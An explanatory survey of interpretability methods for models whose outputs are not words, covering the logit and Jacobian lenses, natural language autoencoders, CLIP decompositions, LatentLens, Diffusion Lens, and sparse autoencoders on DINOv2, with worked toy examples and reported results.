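# Interpreting models whose outputs are not words: vision encoders, embedding models, robot policies and world models

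## Why a vocabulary makes language models easier to read

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which carries what the network has computed so far. Researchers can record all these numbers, but understanding what they mean is much harder. Most interpretability methods are attempts to translate activations into something a person can understand.

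This translation has gone furthest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly because a language model's last step already converts an activation into scores for words. Many other models have no such step. A vision encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), which other software then uses to search for, classify or describe the image. A text embedding model does the same for a passage of text, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings by comparing their vectors. A robot policy takes in camera images, usually with an instruction, and outputs motor commands. A world model predicts how an environment will change, often given some action, and its prediction may be a picture or a vector. Researchers who want to interpret these models have had to find a substitute for words. Following one activation through a language model to the end is the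 easiest way to see what that substitute has to replace.

### From an activation to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each position in a text by a vector of 1,600 numbers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

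The blogger nostalgebraist tried applying this last step too early, to activations from the middle of GPT-2, and described the results in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The method, the logit lens, takes an activation h from any layer, normalises it as the model would normalise its final vector, and multiplies it by the unembedding W:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the vocabulary has three tokens. Normalising here means dividing the vector by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). Each token's score is the dot product of that vector and the token's row.

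| Token | Row of W | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 3) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 | 72% |
| cup | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | 27% |
| blue | (1, −2) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.0 | 1% |

Someone who knew nothing else about this activation would now know that it favours "hot".

The same activation could also occur in a robot policy, whose final layer is an action head. For simplicity, this action head can reuse the first two rows of the table. The outputs are again 3.0 and 2.0, but the first row now stands for centimetres to the right and the second for centimetres upwards, so the arm moves 3 cm right and 2 cm up. This fully describes what the robot will do next, but not the reason for it. The arm could be steering around a hot cup or reaching for a handle.

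The number of rows in the output matrix also matters. GPT-2 has 50,257 rows for 1,600 dimensions, so almost any change to an activation raises some tokens' scores and lowers others. A linear action head with seven outputs has only seven rows, so in an activation of the same size, at least 1,593 independent directions have no effect on the command. Later computation may depend on what the policy stores along those directions, but we can't read it by applying the action head.

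It is a little surprising that the logit lens works even on language models, because a network that rotated its vectors at every layer could perform the same computation, yet the lens would return gibberish. According to *interpreting GPT*, the lens works because each layer adds a correction to the existing vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the whole network in one coordinate system. On GPT-2, the lens often returned nonsense at the earliest layers, followed by words of roughly the right type and then better guesses. Midway through a passage about a "model with 175" billion parameters, for instance, the top guess for the next word was "million".

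*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known defects of the logit lens: it is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some language models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, an earlier fix, adds a trained correction at each layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), fitted so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This training makes the readout good at predicting the output, but the correction can hide what the layer currently holds, which is what a researcher looking for intermediate steps wants to see.

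### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started by asking which tokens a slight change to a given activation would make the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text.

To answer it, they take the activation at one layer and position and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would alter each number in the final residual stream, at that position and at all later ones. The grid of sensitivities is a Jacobian matrix. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up two things, the model's general disposition to express a concept and the particular use of that concept in that prompt. The researchers therefore average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which leaves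 one fixed matrix J per layer. Reading an activation then takes one extra multiplication:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the same as the logit lens. In the toy example, suppose an earlier layer holds the same content rotated by a quarter-turn, as (4, −3). The logit lens would give "blue" the highest score, 2.0, and "hot" the lowest. A J that undoes the rotation maps (4, −3) back to (3, 4), so "hot" scores highest again.

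Gurnee and colleagues claim that the lens reads contents the model could verbalise, even if it doesn't. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction and left the rest of the activation alone, the model answered "Rugby". Some success is to be expected, since the lens is built from effects on output tokens. In a more informative experiment, they split the internal representation of a concept into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

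The Jacobian lens was also better than its predecessors at finding intermediate steps. On a prompt that led through Mars to the colour red, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write. He suggests that a fitted correction like the tuned lens picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model only computes in later layers. A Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that later processing.

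The vocabulary limits the lens to concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to score longer phrases. The readout is also a list that doesn't show how its concepts relate. It is mostly noise in about the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it shows little beyond the upcoming output, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model, partly because a well-practised behaviour may never pass through the directions it reads.

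Replications have been mixed. Nanda and two junior colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from just 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typing errors, but not on poetry or arithmetic, which Nanda thinks may be due to their own mistakes or a weaker model. On questions with a hidden intermediate fact, editing that fact did change the answer, but editing the answer directly always worked better, so the test gave little support to the idea that the model reasoned through the intermediate fact. He still considers the lens useful for generating hypotheses, but less useful for confirming them.

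*Small models have a global workspace* tested five much smaller models with Anthropic's code. In two versions of GPT-2, the lens could read the intermediate fact in 13 of the 22 questions that the models answered correctly, but swapping the fact never changed the answer. In three Qwen3 models, the swap changed it in 38% to 49% of cases. These results show that a model may not be using a fact that the lens can read. The samples are small (one model contributed eight questions) and cover only two model families, so they don't show which difference between the families is responsible.

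*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) also offers some theoretical support. It reports that changes along the lens's directions grow more across layers than changes along random directions do, and stay more consistent between positions and contexts. That would explain why a signal remains after averaging over a thousand prompts. But the signal has to reach the chosen target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the standard recipe to Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times, and the lens produced only punctuation for the first three loops. The influence of those loops died out before reaching the final state, and measuring their effect on a nearer state fixed the problem.

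Calculating J doesn't require words. The same method could compute how an activation affects a motor command, but the rows would be labelled in centimetres. (Researchers have applied the lens to a robot, Galaxea G0.5, whose policy also writes a plan in words.) Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a language model's internal working format is so word-like because the model can act only by producing tokens. If so, models with other kinds of output should also have internal states that are less tied to words, and a better lens on the vocabulary would not help much with them.

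### Natural language autoencoders

Even in a language model, a ranked list of tokens is a thin description. Another Anthropic team had already published a method in May 2026 that produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Their joint loss is the squared distance between the original h and the reconstruction ĥ:

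loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that allow a closer reconstruction. No one supplies a correct explanation at this stage, and nothing in the loss requires the description to be true, or even readable. The method relies on its initial training for that. The team first trained both copies on summaries of the input texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty then kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from that starting point. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the training on summaries and 60–80% by the end.

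The descriptions have some causal connection to behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This produced endings such as "a ferocious mouse" about half the time. The method has also led to discoveries that the team could check by other means. An early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

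The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how often false or unsupported claims appeared with the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example from their tests, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

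The descriptions were still useful. A separate language model given only these descriptions could answer classification questions about the source with 79–86% accuracy. The error rate measures agreement with the text, so a correct statement about something the model had inferred would count as unsupported if the text did not imply it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test itself is flawed. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the right activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a misleading nickname can pick out the right person. The evidence on training fits this argument fairly well. If better reconstruction meant truer descriptions, one would hope to see the rate of false claims fall as reconstruction improved.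 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw it stay flat, and Lek and colleagues, who retrained the method on three open models, saw it rise.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially improved the accuracy of the descriptions by adding a short final training phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The main drawback was some loss of sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had artificially injected. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Long training could also make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks, even while reconstruction kept improving.

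### What has to replace the vocabulary

A vocabulary therefore helps the researcher in two ways. First, it names internal directions, because each row of the unembedding is a direction, learned in training, with a word attached. Second, it makes those names easy to check, because anyone can write text that should bring out a concept and nearly identical text that should not. Lek and colleagues use the pair "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which contain the same words but differ in who did the lending. The error rates above could also be measured because the sources were text, so a language model could check thousands of claims against them.

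Natural language autoencoders rely on both. The verbaliser can write because it is a copy of a model that writes, and it learned its style from summaries of text. A copy of a robot policy can only produce motor commands. Checking a proposed name is also slower with a robot policy, since the robot may have to run through an entire episode, in simulation or on real hardware.

A vocabulary provides a readout space, the set of human-understandable items into which researchers translate a model's internal state. For the lenses, these items are tokens. For other models, they can be images, squares on a board, physical quantities such as speed, or kinds of behaviour. The choice of readout space limits what a reading can contain, because a state that matches nothing in it will appear as the nearest available item or as noise.

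Researchers connect activations to these spaces with a few standard tools, which the robot with the hot cup can illustrate. A linear probe is "a freshly fitted linear decoder" (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*, 2026). The researcher records activations from many episodes, labels each one "hot" or "cold", and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that, for an activation vector h, w · h + b is positive when the cup is hot. The researcher has to think of the property beforehand. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the cup is hot, but that information may not affect how the arm moves.

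A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder assigns each direction a strength fᵢ, usually zero, and a decoder adds up the directions in those proportions to give the reconstruction ĥ. A common form of the loss is

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. A direction together with the inputs on which it is active is called a feature. Features are initially unnamed, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and propose a name. For a language model, those inputs are passages of text. For a robot, they are moments in a video, where the cup, the lighting and the position of the arm may all have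 changed together.

Two further tools, activation patching and steering, test what causes the model's behavior. In activation patching, the researcher runs the robot once with a hot cup and once with a cold one, then copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the arm now moves around the cold cup, the copied activation contains something that causes the detour. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE or a row of the Jacobian lens.

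Choosing α takes care. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, which offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, warns that it is easy to push a swap too far in smaller models. If α is too large, a language model usually writes nonsense, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. A robot only moves differently, as it also would if the intervention had worked, so a change in its movement is weak evidence of success until the researcher has tried a random direction of the same length.

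## CLIP: describing an image encoder with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the easiest vision encoder to interpret in words. Like other vision encoders, it outputs vectors, but OpenAI trained it together with a second encoder that turns text into vectors of the same length. A researcher can therefore compare an image's vector with the vector of any phrase.

### Training images and captions together

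Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million captioned images from the internet. They first tried to train a model to write each image's caption. A simpler model that predicted the caption's words in no particular order learned to recognise objects three times as fast, and matching images to whole captions was four times as efficient as that simpler model. They used matching for CLIP, so its image encoder never learned to produce words.

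Each training step uses a batch of N pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case). The image encoder produces a vector xᵢ for each image and the text encoder a vector yⱼ for each caption, all scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss for image i is

loss = −log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

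This loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. The temperature τ, which reached 0.01 during training, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two.

CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't trained on. The text encoder processes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and the model predicts the category whose phrase is closest to the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an older network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

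Scoring an image against a set of phrases is the same calculation as a language model's last step, with phrase vectors as the rows of the unembedding matrix. Researchers can add a row for any phrase they choose. But the score only measures how well a whole phrase fits a whole image. To find out what the encoder combined to produce the image vector, researchers have to decompose it.

### Splitting the vector between heads and patches

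*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One extra position, the class token, collects information from the patches, and one more matrix multiplication turns its final state into the image vector.

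Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the image vector is a sum of the layers' contributions. Each attention layer, which moves information between positions, has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head's output is a weighted sum over patches. The attention layers' contribution to the image vector is therefore a sum of vectors, one for each combination of layer, head and patch, all in the space that CLIP shares with text.

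Suppose an encoder has only two heads and two patches, and each of its vectors has two components, the first along the text direction for "red" and the second along the text direction for "cup".

| | Patch showing the cup | Patch showing the table | Both patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2.0, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.0) | (2.4, 0.1) |
| Head B | (0.1, 3.0) | (0.0, 0.3) | (0.1, 3.3) |
| Both heads | (2.1, 3.1) | (0.4, 0.3) | (2.5, 3.4) |

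The bottom-right cell is the image vector before scaling. The row totals suggest that head A contributes the colour and head B contributes the object. The column totals show that most of the evidence comes from the patch with the cup.

The real model has far more terms, but few of them affect its accuracy much. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the non-attention layers with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell by only about one to three percentage points. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also had little effect. This left 64 attention heads to explain in ViT-L, the version they studied most closely.

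The TextSpan algorithm labels a head by choosing from a pool of 3,498 image descriptions generated with ChatGPT. It records the head's output for many images and picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in those outputs. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Without the removal step, a head labeled "red" would probably get "scarlet" as its next label.

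Many heads had a theme. The top descriptions for one head were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, while those for other heads covered colours, numbers of objects or places. Splitting a head's output by image patch gave some support to the labels. For one geographical head, the patches that contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" showed the Eiffel Tower.

Gandelsman and colleagues also replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 chosen descriptions, and the model still classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.3% originally. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head in this model can vary along only 64 dimensions, so 60 independent directions cover nearly all of them, whatever the descriptions mean. A more informative result is that the descriptions outperformed random vectors at every set size tested, starting from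 10.

The researchers tested the labels more directly by removing heads. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds, and models tend to classify the birds by background. Removing the heads labelled as concerned with location raised ViT-L's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 58% in the best of five attempts. In the larger ViT-H, removing the location heads raised accuracy only from 37% to 43%.

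The method measures only direct contributions to the image vector, so it misses the effects early layers have by changing what later heads do. Some heads had no clear theme. They may have none, or the pool may have lacked the right descriptions. The researchers had extended the pool by hand with more examples of patterns they noticed, so it partly reflects what they expected to find.

### Writing an image as a sum of words

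Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, ignore the heads and decompose the final image vector. Their vocabulary consists of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. If C is the matrix with these phrases' vectors as its columns and z is the image vector, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

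‖C · w − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

This resembles the loss of a sparse autoencoder, except that the dictionary is fixed in advance and every entry already has a name. The result is usually a list of 5 to 20 phrases. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

For example, suppose an image of a red cup has z = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), and the vocabulary has three words whose vectors are at right angles to each other: "cup" (1, 0, 0), "red" (0, 1, 0) and "wooden" (0, 0, 1). In this case, the solution is to subtract λ from each number in z and replace any negative result with zero. With λ = 0.2, the image becomes 0.5 "cup" + 0.5 "red", and "wooden" gets a weight of zero.

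Now suppose the vocabulary has "bowl", with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), instead of "cup". The best solution is 0.42 "bowl" + 0.5 "red". This description is wrong, yet "bowl" has almost as much weight as "cup" did. The only sign of the mistake is that the squared error, the first term of the formula, has risen from 0.09 to about 0.20.

This warning is not much use in practice, because SpLiCE's reconstructions are poor to begin with. Their cosine similarity to the original vectors was often no higher than that of reconstructions made from a dictionary of random vectors, even though SpLiCE's reconstructions classified images almost as well as the originals. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly noise unrelated to an image's meaning. It could also include meaningful information that can't be expressed in one or two words, and their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.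 The vocabulary was too small for ImageNet, which includes species such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding ImageNet's class names improved accuracy considerably.

SpLiCE is still good at summarising large collections of images, where a person can check the result by looking at them. In CIFAR100, a set of small labelled images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts in the "woman" class. Bhalla and colleagues went through the 600 images in that class and found at least 70 of women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. They also edited the descriptions by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, which reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69% but accuracy at classifying gender by only one point. The edit changed the reconstructed vector that a classifier receives, so it doesn't show how the encoder detects glasses.

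### The gap between images and text

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of space, unlike those in the toy example. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the image and text vectors, on a sphere of radius 1, and called this the modality gap. According to Bhalla and colleagues, two images usually have a clearly positive cosine similarity, while an image and a caption have one closer to zero. Under these conditions, no sum of text vectors with positive weights would get close to an image vector. SpLiCE therefore first subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average phrase vector from each phrase vector. This makes the centres coincide, but any other difference between the two regions remains.

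CLIP's loss allows the gap because it depends only on the differences between similarities. An image that scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the others has the same loss as one that scores 0.9 and 0.7.

The cause of the gap is less settled. Liang and colleagues found that even an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. Two encoders with different random weights start with different cones, and they argued that training keeps the cones apart. However, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors overlapped at first, but at a low temperature they separated as soon as training began. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already attributed the gap to the training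 method after removing the other suspected causes, and proposed the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other explanations, including insufficient training and biased data.

Mager and colleagues reduced the gap by sometimes comparing images with other images, and captions with other captions, during training. Models trained this way matched images to captions as well as models trained with the standard loss, and were better at classification. This method requires further training. Attempts to narrow the gap in a finished model have sometimes made the model perform worse.

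### Features shared by images and words

Sparse autoencoders avoid the fixed word list, but their features still need names. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Papadimitriou and colleagues in which most features of such autoencoders were active only for images or only for text. Checking which words activate a CLIP feature would therefore usually fail to give it a name.

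Qin and colleagues instead changed how CLIP is trained. They widened its output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and replaced every negative number with zero. Two vectors without negative numbers have a similarity of zero only if they have no active (nonzero) features in common. The encoders therefore have to activate some of the same features for an image and its caption, while keeping most features inactive to separate the image from the wrong captions. In the sparser of the two models they trained, about 0.5% of features were active for a typical input.

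To name the features, the researchers ran 98,619 English words through the text encoder and recorded which ones activated each feature most. For most features, the top words matched the top images well. The "dog" feature was active for photos and drawings of dogs and for the written word "dog". Other features fit their one-word names less closely. The images for a "British" feature showed currency, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities. A feature for the dog rose was also active for the plant's red fruit, and early in training it had been active for red fruit and various animals.

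The less sparse model averaged 75.6% on six classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model. It was worse at finding the right image for a caption (43.7% correct on the first attempt, compared with 45.5%), perhaps because it concentrates on the main subject of each image. When Qin and colleagues attached the sparser encoder to a language model, they could change its description of a dog into one of a cat by suppressing one set of features and boosting another. Strongly boosting many features tended to produce long, broken answers. These results don't directly explain the ordinary CLIP encoders already in use, which may have learned different concepts.

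Even an accurate name can leave out how much of the image a feature depends on. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or to a bit of fur. They cut two overlapping crops from an image, one patch apart. The pixels in the overlap are identical, so any change in where a feature is active there must come from the pixels' position or surroundings. They classed features as local if their activity stayed in place and as image-wide if it moved around.

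In one CLIP model, 27,887 of the 32,768 features were local. Removing these cut the score on a segmentation task, which requires labelling each part of an image, from 26.7 to 13.9. Removing the image-wide features barely changed the score, which is partly to be expected because there were far fewer of them. On classification, removing the local features reduced accuracy in this model but increased it in a version that takes larger images. Whether a feature stays in place is also only an indirect sign of how much of the image it uses. Some of the image-wide features were active for sets of images with little in common, so they may not have a clear meaning.

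### Comparing image patches with words in context

Many chatbots that accept images combine a vision encoder such as CLIP with a language model. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's patch vectors into visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the prompt. Researchers can then apply the logit lens to the visual tokens, but it works poorly. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LATENTLENS* that it gave an interpretable result for only 24% of visual tokens, averaged over 15 models. Comparing the tokens with the language model's input vectors for words gave one for 32%.

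Their own method, LatentLens, worked for 68%. It runs about three million image captions through the language model and stores the activations of individual words at several layers, along with their captions. It then finds the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to a visual token. A patch showing a church tower might match "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The matches can include whole words such as "belfry", which the model's vocabulary splits into three pieces.

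The logit lens also has the disadvantage of showing what might come next. For a picture of the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato". Another reason for the difference is that visual tokens entering the language model were most similar to words it had already processed for several layers, often 8 or 16. The projector's output seems to match the meaning of a word in context, which a list of isolated words doesn't capture. LatentLens did almost as well with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, although the projector was still trained on captions.

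The 68% depends on a generous definition of "interpretable". GPT-5 labelled a token interpretable if any of the five closest words described something in the patch, something related to it or something elsewhere in the image. Its labels agreed substantially with human annotators' labels.

The nearest phrase can also be systematically wrong. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues reported that in three existing models, a few stored activations, or "hubs", were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each dimension by its own average and spread removed the hubs, and 50–80% of tokens were then interpretable at every layer. They have not yet studied whether what LatentLens finds in a token affects the model's answers.

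### Turning internal states into pictures

Images contain a lot that is hard to put into a short phrase, so some researchers use pictures as the readout space. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, began with systems that generate images from text. These consist of a text encoder and a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image that fits the encoder's output. The Diffusion Lens takes the encoder's activations h from an earlier layer, normalises them as usual and passes them to the diffusion model:

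image = Diffusion(norm(h))

This method is the logit lens with an image generator in place of the unembedding. A kangaroo appeared in images generated from the early layers, while a dik-dik, a small antelope that is rarer in the training data, appeared only in those from later layers. When a prompt described two coloured objects, images from the middle layers often had the right colours on the wrong objects.

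*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the CLIP image encoder in Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator whose diffusion model can turn CLIP's image vectors back into pictures. Decoding the whole residual stream worked reasonably well, and the pictures began to resemble the input around layer 30 of 48. Decoding the output of a single attention head mostly failed, and many heads produced similar pictures that had little to do with the input. This is probably because one head supplies only a small part of the vector, while the diffusion model learned from complete vectors.

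Their alternative, the Diffusion Steering Lens, amplifies a head's contribution and isolates it from everything that follows. They run the encoder once on the real image and once on random noise, which gives two outputs for the head, x and x*. In the noise run, they replace x* with

x* + α(x − x*)

where α is 100. They then fix the outputs of all later heads and layers at their values from the noise run, so that the change can only reach the image vector directly, and decode the result. Values of α above 10 gave stable pictures, while lower ones gave noisy ones.

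Two experiments tested whether these pictures can be used to find the heads that matter. In the first, removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the image vector more, though not always, possibly because other heads compensated. In the second, the researchers pasted an object such as a flower onto photos and used a vision-language model to find the heads whose pictures showed it. Removing those heads moved the image vector back towards that of the original photo. This worked better than choosing heads at random and almost as well as choosing them by directly measuring their effect.

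A picture of a head's output can still mislead. Amplifying a contribution a hundredfold may change its content, and the diffusion model can add details that weren't in the output, much as natural language autoencoders produce made-up names. For now, the method also only works on encoders that already have a diffusion model that can decode their vectors.

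## DINOv2: finding features in an image encoder trained without text

DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, is a vision encoder trained on images alone. Other software uses the vectors it produces to recognise objects, trace their outlines, estimate their distance and help robots see. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so researchers can't identify what a vector represents by comparing it with phrases.

During training, two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. A small network on top of each copy scores its output against 128,000 learned reference vectors, called prototypes, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The student has to match the teacher:

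loss = −Σₖ pₖ(teacher) · log pₖ(student)

The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, so no one has to label the images. A second loss of the same kind covers patches hidden from the student and uses another 128,000 prototypes. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this training encourages DINOv2 to represent each patch as a mixture of prototypes.

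The prototypes resemble a vocabulary, but they have no words attached, and software that uses DINOv2 normally discards them. Researchers have had to name the model's features in other ways, starting with pictures.

### Synthetic pictures and real ones

Feature visualisation produces a picture for a single unit, meaning one of the numbers in an activation. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit, and adjusts all the pixels to make the unit more active. After many repetitions, the image makes the unit about as active as it can be. If the image is full of feathers, the researcher might conclude that the unit detects feathers.

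Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such a picture can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photos. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an older image classifier. The circuit detects whether an input is a photo or a synthetic image, then passes on the signal from a feather unit for photos and from a doughnut unit for synthetic images. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photos, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

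Few models are likely to contain such a trap, so the researchers' test of the unmodified network matters more. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activations it produced in earlier layers with those produced by real photos. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic cat image were about as different from those for a cat photo as the activations for a pizza photo were.

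Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can infer very little about a function's other values from its maximum and minimum. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 1 on the same synthetic image and their minimum of 0 on the same grey one. The first could give 0.9 for every photo of a dog and the second 0.1, and their visualisations would still be identical. Without further knowledge of the unit, no way of interpreting the visualisations guarantees a better prediction than guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and the experiments used older networks rather than DINOv2. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, and looking at real images as well.

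Researchers can also misread a unit or feature from the real images that activate it most, because those images usually have several things in common. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched SAE features to labels people had given to photos. The top four images for the feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. For "orange upperparts", the top images included birds that were orange only underneath. Without the labels, a researcher might not have noticed either problem.

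### Dictionaries that change from run to run

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly try to name SAE features instead. But a second SAE trained on the same activations can produce different features. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by training each SAE four times and changing only the random seed. They paired up the features of two dictionaries in the best possible way and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs:

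stability = max over pairings of (1/n) Σ dᵢ · d′ᵢ

Here dᵢ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and d′ᵢ is its partner's. Two identical dictionaries score 1, whatever order their features come in. A common design called TopK, which keeps only the K strongest features for each input, scored 0.54 on DINOv2. The researchers interpret a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features survive and the rest are new. Every feature shifting somewhat could also produce that average.

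Their remedy is to build each direction out of real activations. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters and store the centres as the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary D is then

D = W · C + Λ

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small correction. A feature could be 70% one cluster centre and 30% another, for example, but it can't point far away from anything that images actually produce. With this constraint, stability rose to 0.93, while the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed hardly changed (89.3%, compared with 89.5%).

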